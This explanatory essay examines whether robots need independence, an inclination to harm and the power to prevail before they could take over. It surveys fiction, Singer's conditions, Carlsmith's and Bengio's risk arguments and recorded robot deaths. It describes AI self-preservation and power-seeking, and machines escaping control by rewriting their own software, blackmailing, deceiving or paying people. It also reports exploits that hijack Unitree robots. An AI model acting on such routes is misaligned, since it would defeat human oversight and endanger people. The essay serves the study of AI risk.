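# Conditions under which a robot poses a threat to humans

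## What is meant by a robot, a threat and a condition

The dangers robots pose to people range from a factory arm striking a worker to the machine uprisings of science fiction. One way to judge the danger is to identify the conditions, usually three, that robots would have to meet before they could threaten humanity as a whole. Independence means that robots can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. An inclination to harm is any goal or disposition that leads a robot to act against people, with or without hostility. The power to prevail is the ability to overcome human resistance, including attempts to switch the robot off. If a takeover requires all three, people can prevent it by keeping any one of them absent, however far the other two have advanced.

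The argument is attractive because one success out of three is enough. It also depends heavily on how its terms are defined, and people who disagree about it are often thinking of different machines or different disasters.

### Origins of the idea

The word "robot" and the idea of a robot revolt both come from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. He adapted the word from a Slavonic term for forced labour and imagined a company that mass-produces artificial workers, who then rise up and kill almost everyone. His characters disagree about why. Dr. Gall, one of the company's scientists, blames himself for having changed the robots' character: "they became aware of their strength and now they hate us". Helena, a campaigner for robot rights, had urged him to make the change, and she admits that she was afraid of the robots. Busman, the commercial director, attributes the revolt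 to the sheer number of robots rather than to hatred. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* treats the play as an allegory of class, with the robots standing in for downtrodden workers, and treats the later fear of robot uprisings as an over-literal reading of it. That is a fair warning against using *R.U.R.* as evidence about machines.

By the time Isaac Asimov began writing, around 1940, the robot that destroys its maker had become a stock plot, and he was tired of it. His alternative was the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence as long as doing so conflicts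 with neither of the other two. Of the three conditions, the Laws address only inclination. They do not limit a robot's strength or specify who fuels or builds it. Even the Second Law depends on the robot's inclination, because an order to stop works only if the robot is disposed to obey, whereas cutting the current stops any robot that runs on it. Asimov based many of his plots on ways in which the Laws go wrong.

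In *March of the Machines* (1997), the British cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a machine takeover was therefore all but inevitable. Nobody would have to design the machines to be hostile, because economic incentives would drive automation forward, arms races would push military robots towards greater autonomy, and machines that modified themselves towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being switched off. The publisher's blurb predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans within ten to fifty. The first prediction had failed by 2002, and the period for the second runs until 2047.

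Reviewers raised more basic objections to Warwick's argument. John Durant wrote in the *New Statesman* that the computers of the day were "expressions of our power" and threatened no one. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in the journal *Human Physiology*, questioned whether machines would have the power to prevail, pointing out that if some rebelled, people could use others against them. Warwick had still gone beyond Čapek by proposing a mechanism, in which competition might produce both the inclination to resist people and the means of doing so without anybody having chosen either.

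### Robots and AI systems

A robot is a machine with a body that senses, decides and acts on the physical world. The international standards body ISO (2021) gives a similar but more technical definition, describing a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that powered parts move it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without a human stepping in. ISO therefore classes an arm that a person steers from the next room as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), keeps this definition. It also defines the humanoid robot, which has a body, head and limbs, as one kind among many, alongside wheeled platforms, gantries and wearable frames.

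An AI system, as distinct from a robot, is software without a body. It can write a letter or break into a computer network, but it can move physical objects only through a machine or a person. However, ISO counts the control system, including its software, as part of the robot, so a program that answers questions on a server can become part of a robot when it is used to control one.

Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3. Within weeks, people had connected it to robot arms and used it to paint a bridge and slice cucumbers, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions and left the movements to a specialised robotics model, whereas Astra specified the exact positions for the gripper. Nvidia found that an agent built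 on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time in a simulated test of handling objects, against 51% for the best specialised model in the ranking, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica porque sus modelos generales ya pueden controlar robots* (2026). OpenAI has since moved its robotics researchers onto other teams, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team as its general-purpose AI models start running robots*.

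Astra is somewhat less capable than its simulated score suggests. It pauses for seconds between movements, which is far too slow for most robotics tasks, according to Understanding Robots. It also runs on remote servers, so the robot needs a constant connection, as Infobae reports, citing Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. If the connection drops, such a robot loses its controller unless a smaller onboard model takes over.

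One AI system can also run many robots, most simply by being copied. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, used a single checkpoint (one saved version of a trained model) to control two different two-armed systems and a humanoid, with no extra training for any of them. An earlier model from the same team had needed a separate checkpoint for each body. The humanoid also carried out tasks for which the team had collected training data only on one of the two-armed systems. In simulation, *OmniAct* (2026) trained one policy (the program that turns what a robot senses into movements) on a million different robot bodies, then tested it on bodies that were not used in training.

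A model that can run one robot may not be able to run another. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described the transfer of learned skills between robot bodies as "incredibly difficult". It announced a model that, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, people can adapt to any two-armed robot in a few hours.

Copies of a model do not necessarily communicate with one another. Directing many robots at once requires a system that coordinates them, and warehouses have moved toward such systems. When Amazon's fleet reached one million robots across more than 300 sites, the company announced DeepFleet, a model to coordinate their movement, and expected it to improve their travel time by 10%. Amazon compares DeepFleet to traffic management in a crowded city, so the model chooses the robots' routes while Amazon still decides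 what work they do.

The three conditions, inclination, independence and power, have to apply to the whole collection of robots together with whatever software directs it, because the number of bodies can differ from the number of decision-makers. Inclination depends mostly on the software, and a harmful disposition in one model is present in every body that the model runs. A group of machines can also have independence and power that no member has. For example, a robot that carries shelves cannot repair itself, but a fleet that included repair arms, and machines able to build more of both, might in principle keep itself going.

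### Three scales of threat

"Threat" covers injury to one person, harm to many people, and takeover. A takeover happens when robots or AI systems destroy humanity or gain lasting control over it despite human resistance. If a society willingly handed its affairs to machines and never tried to take them back, that would not be a takeover in this sense, though it might be a terrible mistake.

Suppose a welding arm moving along its programmed path hits and injures a technician standing in the way. The arm depends on the plant for electricity and on people for repairs. It has no goal that sets it against the technician, and a colleague can stop it with a button, though perhaps too late to prevent the injury. The technician is therefore hurt even though none of the three conditions holds. Engineers deal with this kind of danger largely by controlling space. The ISO draft uses the term "restricted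 space" for the region to which limiting devices confine a robot's movements.

Robots can also harm many people without being independent. An army could send a thousand armed drones against a city while its ground crews refuelled and repaired them every night. The drones would have an inclination to harm in the broad sense, since somebody had given them targets. They would not need the power to prevail, because they might kill hundreds of people before the defenders brought the last one down.

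The same dependence looks decisive at the scale of a takeover. If the drones turned on their own ground crews as well, they would soon run out of fuel and lose whatever control they had gained. Robots' dependence on people may therefore be a good reason not to fear a takeover, but it does not protect someone standing next to the welding arm. Many reassurances and warnings about robots shift from one scale to another without notice.

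Asimov met the same difficulty in his fiction. His First Law protects individual human beings. He later added a "Zeroth Law", which protects humanity and takes priority over the First, and then had a robot concede that injury to a person "can be estimated and judged" while humanity is an abstraction.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is something without which an outcome cannot happen. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn, so putting a jar over the candle puts it out, but oxygen alone does not make a candle burn. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. Cutting the mains is sufficient to stop a drill that has no battery, but it is not necessary, since a jammed gear will stop the drill too.

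The claim about robots is a claim about necessary conditions. Let T stand for a takeover, I for independence, H for an inclination to harm and P for the power to prevail. Then the claim is:

T → (I and H and P)

If a takeover happens, then independence, inclination and power were all present. Logicians call the reversed form of such a statement its contrapositive, and the two are equivalent, so whoever accepts the line above must also accept this one:

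(not I) or (not H) or (not P) → not T

If any one of the three conditions is absent, no takeover happens. This second form is the one that matters for safety, because people could prevent a takeover by blocking any one condition. P. W. Singer, an American writer on military robots, counts four conditions instead of three and describes them as necessary. He told TechRadar that the conditions "would have to be met", and in Brookings' *gaming the robot revolution* he wrote that a robot invasion "could only succeed if" people had no useful fail-safe, meaning no working way to stop or override the machines.

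The claim makes the three conditions necessary for a takeover but not sufficient, so it does not include the statement (I and H and P) → T. Of the eight possible combinations of present and absent conditions, it rules out a takeover in the seven where at least one condition is absent. When all three are present, a takeover may or may not follow. For example, robots might be self-sustaining, strong and disposed to act against certain people, such as burglars, without ever trying to rule everybody else.

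If a takeover requires all three conditions, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. For example, someone who accepts that robot independence is necessary, and puts the chance of it by a given date at 2%, has to put the chance of a takeover by that date at 2% or lower. This upper limit is only as reliable as the claim that the conditions are necessary.

That claim is more secure for some conditions than for others. The power to prevail is necessary almost by definition, because a takeover must overcome human resistance, though the definition does not help in recognising that power beforehand. The claim is less secure for independence, because a single possible takeover without it would refute the claim, and *R.U.R.* contains one. Čapek's robots destroy humanity and, in doing so, lose the secret of making more robots. They become able to reproduce only afterwards, when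 two of them acquire love and compassion. A play cannot establish that real machines could do the same, but the plot is not self-contradictory, so the meaning of "takeover" does not make independence necessary. Showing that it is necessary would require evidence about how machines, fuel and factories work.

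## The case that robots are safe while one condition is missing

In 2009, P. W. Singer set out four conditions that would have to be met before the robot revolt in the *Terminator* films could come true, and argued that none had been. He was answering a question from the online magazine Slate. Singer had interviewed scientists, generals, insurgents and human rights activists for *Wired for War*, his book about the growing use of robots in war. American forces had invaded Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots. Six years later, according to his Brookings essay, they had more than 7,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots, and prototypes of the next generation carried machine guns and rockets.

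The reasoning behind such a list has three steps:

1. A takeover requires independence, an inclination to harm and the power to prevail.
2. Today robots lack at least one of these.
3. If the missing condition began to appear, people would notice in time to stop it.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that no takeover can happen now. Reassurance about the next decade also requires step 3, which Singer said the least about. This argument is stronger than the familiar one that machines will never be clever enough, because none of its steps requires robots to stay weak or stupid.

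### Singer's four conditions

The first condition is a survival instinct or a will to power. In the films, Skynet, a computer network built by the American military, starts a nuclear war in self-defence after frightened generals try to take it offline. Singer answered that armies buy robots to take risks in soldiers' place. The Packbot, a machine about the size of a lawnmower, hunted for roadside bombs in Iraq so that soldiers would not have to. One officer told him, "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." A Packbot that fled from bombs would be useless. This is good evidence that armies don't want robots with a survival instinct, but weaker evidence that they won't get them, because Warwick had argued twelve years earlier that competition could produce a will to survive that nobody had asked for.

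Singer's second condition is that the machines be more intelligent than people and also lack qualities such as empathy and ethics. As evidence that machines were not yet that intelligent, he cited his own Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that could not reason its way out from under the sofa. He thought machines might eventually surpass people, given how fast computers were improving, but that this was "by no means certain". To suggest that machines could have empathy, he cited social robotics, a field that tries to give machines humane qualities, and Hanson Robotics, a company that hoped to build robots "capable of love". The Roomba is weaker evidence now that a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra can direct a robot arm. The Hanson example was always weak, because the company only hoped to build such robots, and even if it succeeded, they would not restrain ruthless robots built elsewhere.

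Singer's evidence was strongest for the third condition, independence. The Global Hawk, a drone meant to replace the U-2 spy plane, could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, search for a terrorist for 24 hours, fly home and land. But people still had to refuel it, repair it and update its instructions. Independence is treated as a separate condition because a robot can be this capable in the air and still need people to keep it running.

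Some roboticists were working on independence directly. In 2001 Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and chaired iRobot, the maker of the Packbot and the Roomba, began a research programme called Living Machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the programme's aim as building robots that would repair themselves, seek out energy and reproduce. Brooks said in 2002 that his group was "a long way from self-reproduction". One of his students, Jessica Banks, was trying to build a Lego robot that could assemble a copy of itself from the same small set of parts. Brooks said that this was very easy in a computer simulation, but that in the real world the mechanical properties of the parts matter.

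Even a complete success with Lego would have left the robot dependent on people for its bricks, motors and small computers. Singer's third condition therefore covers several achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is for a machine to plug itself in. Assembling a copy of itself from finished parts is much harder, and the machine would still depend on the factories that made those parts.

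Singer's fourth condition is the lack of any useful fail-safe, by which he meant a way to shape robots' decisions as well as a way to stop them. He found it hard to believe that a generation raised on *Terminator* films would forget to include one. But in Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*, he explained that an army might not want a convenient off switch, because a robot sent after Osama bin Laden would be worthless if bin Laden could reach round its back and turn it off. A weapon's designers therefore have a motive to make the switch harder to use, since it must work only for the owner.

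Singer told TechRadar that the conditions set too high a barrier in the short term. In *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*, an interview about *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) said that he did not expect a world of machine uprisings "any time soon", though he thought people's dependence on technology might be a better guide to the future than *The Terminator*.

### Surprise, and how the lists line up

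Singer gave Gizmodo a different list of four conditions. It still includes self-preservation, independence and missing fail-safes, but drops superior intelligence without empathy. The new condition is that the robots would have to gain their advantages in a way that took people by surprise.

Surprise is an odd item on the list because it concerns whether people notice the other conditions arriving, rather than a property of robots. This makes it Singer's version of step 3. He argued that progress is gradual, since "you don't get super-intelligent robots without first having semi-super-intelligent robots," and that somebody would push back at each stage. But he conceded that if the machines improve exponentially, the last stages may come too quickly for people to see.

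Noticing a danger also doesn't guarantee that people will stop it. Singer told Gizmodo that people could simply give up working on dangerous systems, provided that they also gave up "war, capitalism and the human instinct for science and invention". If he is right, people might see a condition being met, understand what it meant, and carry on. A takeover doesn't strictly require surprise either, because a strong enough force can beat an opponent who has had plenty of warning. Surprise therefore fits better as part of the power to prevail than as a separate condition.

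| Condition | Singer's list in Brookings and TechRadar | Singer's list in Gizmodo |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to harm | Survival instinct or will to power; no empathy or ethics | Self-preservation and ambition |
| Independence | Robots fuel, repair and reproduce themselves | No remaining dependence on humans |
| Power to prevail | Intelligence above the human level; no useful fail-safe | No fail-safe; surprise |

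The match is imperfect. Singer's fail-safe condition includes the ability to shape the machines' decisions, which is a way of influencing their inclination. The bigger mismatch is in the first row. A drone with a list of human targets is inclined to harm in the broad sense, but it has no survival instinct or ambition, so it does not meet Singer's first condition.

The more broadly a condition is defined, the more likely it is to be necessary, but the harder it is to keep absent. Engineers can probably avoid building a lust for power into a bomb-disposal robot. It is much harder to ensure that a robot has no goal that could ever bring it into conflict with someone. Singer's narrow version makes step 2 easy to defend but leaves step 1 open to a counterexample, a robot that does enormous harm with no wish to survive. The broad version makes step 1 easier to defend and step 2 harder.

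### Three places to intervene

Much of the argument's appeal is practical, because different people largely control the three conditions. Developers who write and train the software have the most influence over inclination. Independence depends on fuel depots, repair shops and parts factories. The power to prevail depends on weapons, access to networks and who controls the off switch. A government that could not get companies to agree on a robot's goals could still insist that people do the refuelling. A mistake about one condition leaves the safeguards on the other two in place, so long as the same event does not defeat all three.

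People can also limit a robot's independence and power without knowing why it might revolt. Fiction tends to offer two motives. In some stories, such as *R.U.R.*, robots rebel because people mistreat them. In others, weapons come to treat their makers as enemies. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), United Nations soldiers must wear a device so that their own robotic weapons do not kill them. Treating robots well might remove the first motive, but it would not stop a weapon that cannot tell its own side from the other. Withholding fuel would eventually stop both kinds of robot, if people still controlled the fuel.

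Another attraction of the claim is that people can check it. An observer can tell whether a Global Hawk is independent of people by watching whether a ground crew services it after it lands. A stricter test would be to keep people out of a robot depot and measure how long the machines kept running. An engineer can test an off switch by pressing it, although a test on a cooperative machine reveals little about whether the switch would work on a resistant one. Inclination is the hardest of the three conditions to check, because machines with many different goals could all have behaved well so far.

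Forecasts of a takeover often give an observer much less to check. According to the Daily Herald, Singer's book quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted more than fifteen years earlier that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended". Vinge's prediction includes no conditions between those two events, while Singer's conditions involve fuel, spare parts and off switches, which people can inspect.

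Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, is more dismissive than Singer. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014) describes worry about the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, as "privileging the hypothesis". This means singling out a hypothesis for attention before there is evidence to justify it. Winfield asked readers to imagine someone who raises the possibility of faster-than-light travel within a century and describes nightmarish misuses of it, until they want to ban the research and forget about climate change. Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* reports him as saying that AI is not an "existential" threat and that the real concerns are down-to-earth ones, such as robots that decide on loan applications.

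A list of unmet conditions gives Winfield some support, since a danger that depends on several further developments deserves less attention today than one that depends on none. But his analogy is too favourable to his side, because nobody has a prototype of a faster-than-light engine, whereas Brooks's students were already trying to make a robot that could assemble another, and armies were buying robots by the thousand. If people are working hard to meet a condition, someone should monitor their progress, and the list is useful for that.

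### Later lists for AI in general

More recent writers have also drawn up lists of conditions, mostly with software in mind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve.

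These properties feed into an argument with six premises, all dated to 2070:

1. Systems with all three properties become possible and affordable to build.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
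5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. He put this at about 5% in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

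Carlsmith's list doesn't include fuel, repair or reproduction, and the systems it covers don't need bodies. It also leaves out Singer's survival instinct. Carlsmith argues instead that a capable planner would tend to seek power as an instrumental goal, useful for whatever else it is pursuing, so nobody would have to build in ambition separately. He also asks why people would deploy such a machine. Singer was reassured that no army wants a robot with a will of its own. Carlsmith's third premise describes how an army might acquire one anyway, by choosing a system that looked fine when it arrived.

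Singer's conditions are supposed to be necessary for any takeover, whereas Carlsmith's premises are together sufficient for one particular kind of catastrophe, and he says there are other reasons to worry about AI. If his third premise were false, his argument would fail, but that would rule out only one route to disaster.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Singer's way of thinking. It argues that agency, the ability to achieve goals in the world without help, depends on intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), goal-directedness (the pursuit of objectives) and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome, the paper's example, may be brilliant but has no affordances because they cannot move. Intelligence and affordances correspond roughly to the power to prevail. Goal-directedness is broader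 than an inclination to harm, because most goals do not bring whoever pursues them into conflict with people.

Developers can limit these factors by restricting a system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Bengio and colleagues' main proposal, Scientist AI, is an intelligent system trained to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, with no goals to pursue. It is probably the best current example of an engineering plan based on the idea that a robot is safe while one condition is missing.

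Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and reporting back what happened. The AI's intelligence would be unchanged, but the user would have supplied the goal it lacked. Removing goals from a system therefore protects people only as long as somebody also controls how others use it.

Bengio and colleagues do not include independence among their three factors. They treat it as something a self-preserving AI might seek, because no longer needing people could remove the risk of being switched off. Until then, they argue, it could still gain influence by paying people or hacking infrastructure. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, so a condition may have no single moment when it goes from absent to present. People easily get used to a slow increase, which is a problem for step 3 because it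 depends on them noticing the change.

The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the longest of these lists. It names five dimensions of a system that acts by itself: capability (what it can do), autonomy (how far it acts without approval at each step), access (its channels of influence, including the people who act on its advice), persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (how well it anticipates opponents and adapts to them). It adds the weakness of the surrounding safeguards and, where a system goes wrong by itself, the gap between its behaviour and what its makers intended.

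Sienicki and Sienicki overlap most with Singer on safeguards, where they extend his off switch to cover testing, monitoring and government oversight. They differ most from him on survival. A system can persist without being independent if an institution relies on it and keeps it running. Singer's scheme counts that human labour as protection, but in this case it sustains the process that causes concern.

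Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that such properties form a universal checklist. A system with hardly any autonomy could help a malicious user, and a system without any persistence could do lasting damage with a single action. In its simplest form, the missing-condition argument treats danger as the product of several factors, so setting any one of them to zero sets the danger to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplication as a universal rule. They write the risk from a misaligned autonomous system as an unspecified function of all the factors, and they don't assume that every factor must be high.

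Even if they are right that no checklist covers every AI disaster, there could still be one for a robot takeover, which is all Singer was asking about. Their framework covers human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control, by any route that involves AI, including people misusing it. But the framework is conceptual and has no measurements, so it cannot settle whether a takeover would need every item on Singer's list.

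### A machine that gets round the barriers

Singer himself raised the most serious objection to his argument, writing for Brookings that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each of the barriers. In the Terminator films, Skynet manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs. His examples to TechRadar were false orders emailed to military units and people herded into concentration camps. Skynet also rewrites its own software, which Singer thought might not be far-fetched because researchers were then working on programs that evolve.

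These two tricks undermine different steps of the argument. A machine that rewrites its software can give itself the condition it lacked. Step 1 still holds, since the condition was necessary, but step 2 is now false because the machine acted to make it false. A capable planner with an empty tank might look for somebody to fill it, which a Global Hawk would not do. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

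Step 1 may be false because of blackmail. If robots can force or trick people into fuelling and repairing them, they could take over without becoming independent. Independence would then not be a necessary condition, and the argument would rest on inclination and power alone.

A defender of the list can reply that Skynet could try either trick only if it were already superintelligent and had some way to reach the people it meant to deceive. Until such a machine exists, the fuel truck and the off switch work as Singer described, which is why he was confident only about the short term. But this reply makes the other barriers depend on machines staying below a certain level of intelligence, and machines passing that level is what Singer was least willing to rule out. A ground crew can refuse to refuel a drone, but that helps only if nobody has deceived or threatened the crew into carrying on.

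## The case that the three conditions are the wrong test

A ground crew threatened into refuelling a drone is a problem for one item on Singer's list, but other critics doubt that people should judge robots by such a list at all. The security specialists Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, asked why anyone should worry about a theoretical superintelligent program when more immediate problems are "at our doorstep". Their complaint is about priorities, but it leads to a stronger objection. If no robot meets the three conditions, people may relax about machines that are already dangerous, or about ways of losing control that involve no dangerous robot.

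Defenders of the conditions can reply to all these objections that the conditions concern a takeover by the robots themselves, and that nobody offered them as a guide to every harm. That reply works much better against some objections than others.

### Robots that kill without meeting any condition

On January 25, 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated system was not working properly. A one-ton transfer vehicle was still running, and its arm hit him from behind and killed him. No one found his body for half an hour, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). Williams is usually named as the first person killed by a robot, but records from those years are thin. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins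 and McGlothlin, 1986) presented its own case as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States.

In 1981 a robot arm killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan. Schneier and Ottenheimer quote the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote that the robot had determined that pushing Urada into another machine was "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat". That would give the arm something like an inclination to harm. In Hackaday's account, Urada climbed over a safety fence and accidentally switched the arm on himself. Hackaday's account is more believable, because most industrial arms carry out programmed movements whatever is in the way. The plant had a working fail-safe, since unhooking the fence would have cut the power, but Urada's colleagues did not know that and watched until somebody managed to turn the robot off.

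In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a study from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body, Layne (2023) searched official records of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. In 24, somebody was maintaining the robot at the time, often to clear a jam or clean a sensor. The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, even though annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose about eightfold. The total is uncertain. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne says such deaths are hard to identify because robots have no clear definition.

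Injuries are far more common, though many have little to do with how a robot moves. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, including one for a death and six for permanent total disability. Some claimants had strained their backs lifting parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Claims fell by 51% over the period, perhaps because of better safety standards, though the figure is not adjusted for changes in the number of workers or robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. It attributes 237 of them directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area.

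The same kind of accident still happens. In April 2025 a robot arm killed Ronald Adams at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. His widow's lawsuit alleges that somebody used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism, according to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which cites the Detroit News. On September 21, 2026, workers at a South Korean factory stopped a pallet-loading machine to deal with a fault and restarted it without noticing that a man was still inside. He died four days later, according to *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026).

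None of these machines met any of the three conditions, but the defender's reply fully answers this objection. The deaths refute only the broader claim that robots are harmless when any condition is missing, which Singer did not make. Measures that prevent such deaths, such as fences, training and cutting the power before maintenance, have little to do with preventing a takeover.

The number of deaths may also grow as more robots work outside cages, even if none of the three conditions is any closer to being met. Schneier and Ottenheimer include Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that official reports had linked to more than 40 deaths between January 2016 and September 2023. That is about as many as Layne found in American workplaces over 26 years, although a link to a death does not establish that Autopilot caused it.

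### People who supply the inclination

Weapon makers, unlike the makers of a welding arm, want their machine to be inclined to harm people. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, and it needs no survival instinct to do so. Singer mentions in his Brookings essay that the military asked a robotics firm whether it could design something like the "Hunter-Killer robot of Terminator". He did not think the request silly, since such a machine would have been useful in Iraq.

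A robotic weapon can also kill the soldiers who operate it. In 2007 an anti-aircraft cannon swung out of control and killed nine South African soldiers, firing dozens of rounds in less than a second. Schneier and Ottenheimer mention a possible software failure, so this was probably an accident rather than a case of people supplying the inclination. The incident shows that an off switch helps little when a machine does its damage before anyone can reach the switch.

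A stranger can also supply the inclination by hijacking someone else's robot. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a nearby attacker take complete control of two humanoid and two four-legged models made by Unitree, a Chinese company whose robots are popular partly because they are cheap. To IEEE Spectrum's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). The researchers said that an infected robot could infect others within wireless range without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot.

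Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing one of the affected four-legged models. He said he had tried to warn them and they had ignored him. He and Finisterre had also reported the flaw to Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes.

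The following summer, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a different way for someone nearby to take full control of the G1, one of the same humanoids. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker could turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds, and that a hijacked G1 could attack other G1s around it. Laflamme had tried this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in a warehouse. Unitree responded much better this time, fixing a flaw in its online service within about two months and paying him $5,000. But when he published his findings on August 27, 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a fix for the software on the robot itself, according to *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (SC Media, 2026).

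Unitree may attract more attention than its rivals simply because researchers can afford its robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 was sending sensor data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. They still called its security architecture "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics", which suggests that other commercial robots may be less secure. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, compared the security of six commercial four-legged robots and found large differences. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys, whereas some Unitree flaws involved credentials shared across a whole fleet. The comparison relies on public information, and only 15 of the roughly 130 sources in the survey tested four-legged robots directly.

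A defender of the three conditions can say that a hijacked robot is a tool, like a stolen lorry, that any control it wins belongs to the hijacker, and that it still needs somebody to charge and repair it. This is right about a takeover by robots, since a hijacking supplies only the inclination. But hijacking makes inclination a less reliable safeguard, because even perfect training doesn't help if someone else can replace the robot's software. The change can also happen in minutes, which weakens an argument that relies on people noticing a missing condition as it begins to appear.

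The defender's reply is least reassuring when the people controlling the robots want to rule everyone else. Robots that depend on human labour need only some people to provide it. A regime that used armed robots against its own citizens would have willing mechanics and plenty of fuel, so the robots' dependence would not protect the citizens. Rulers have usually needed soldiers who would obey an order to fire on a crowd, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Armed robots could reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. This would not be a takeover by robots, because people would still be in charge. The claim that the three conditions are necessary for a takeover would therefore remain true, and the country would pass the test for as long as the regime lasted.

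### AI systems that act through people

A world without robots would also pass the test, but an AI system could still do great damage in it. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article for an American military journal, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) pointed to computer worms such as "I Love You" in 2000 and "Code Red" in 2001. These programs had no bodies or hostile feelings, but they disrupted businesses and defence departments around the world by following simple goals that people had given them.

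A worm spreads through computers, but a more capable system could also get people to do physical work for it. Paying them is probably the easiest way, because people already work for clients they never meet. Eshelman and Derrick imagined an AI system that manipulated financial markets and spent the proceeds on satellite access. The company that leased it the bandwidth would be doing ordinary business. A system with a bank account might also order parts from a machine shop and hire a driver to deliver them. Neither the shop nor the driver would need to know who the customer was or what the parts were for.

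Deception could extend this to work that people would refuse if they understood it. Singer worried about tricks such as a false order to a military unit. Threats might work on people who understood the work and would otherwise refuse. These methods also fail in different ways. A hired driver may quit when the payments stop, a deceived soldier when someone explains the truth, and a blackmail victim when exposure no longer seems worse than obeying.

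Evidence that machines could persuade people to act for them was thin in 2015. Derrick had built an automated interviewer to help border officials identify deceitful travellers, and his team had tested it in a field study with US Customs and the FBI. Eshelman and Derrick thought the work showed, to some degree, that a machine could be persuasive. But travellers at a border have strong reasons to answer questions whoever asks, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would run errands for a machine.

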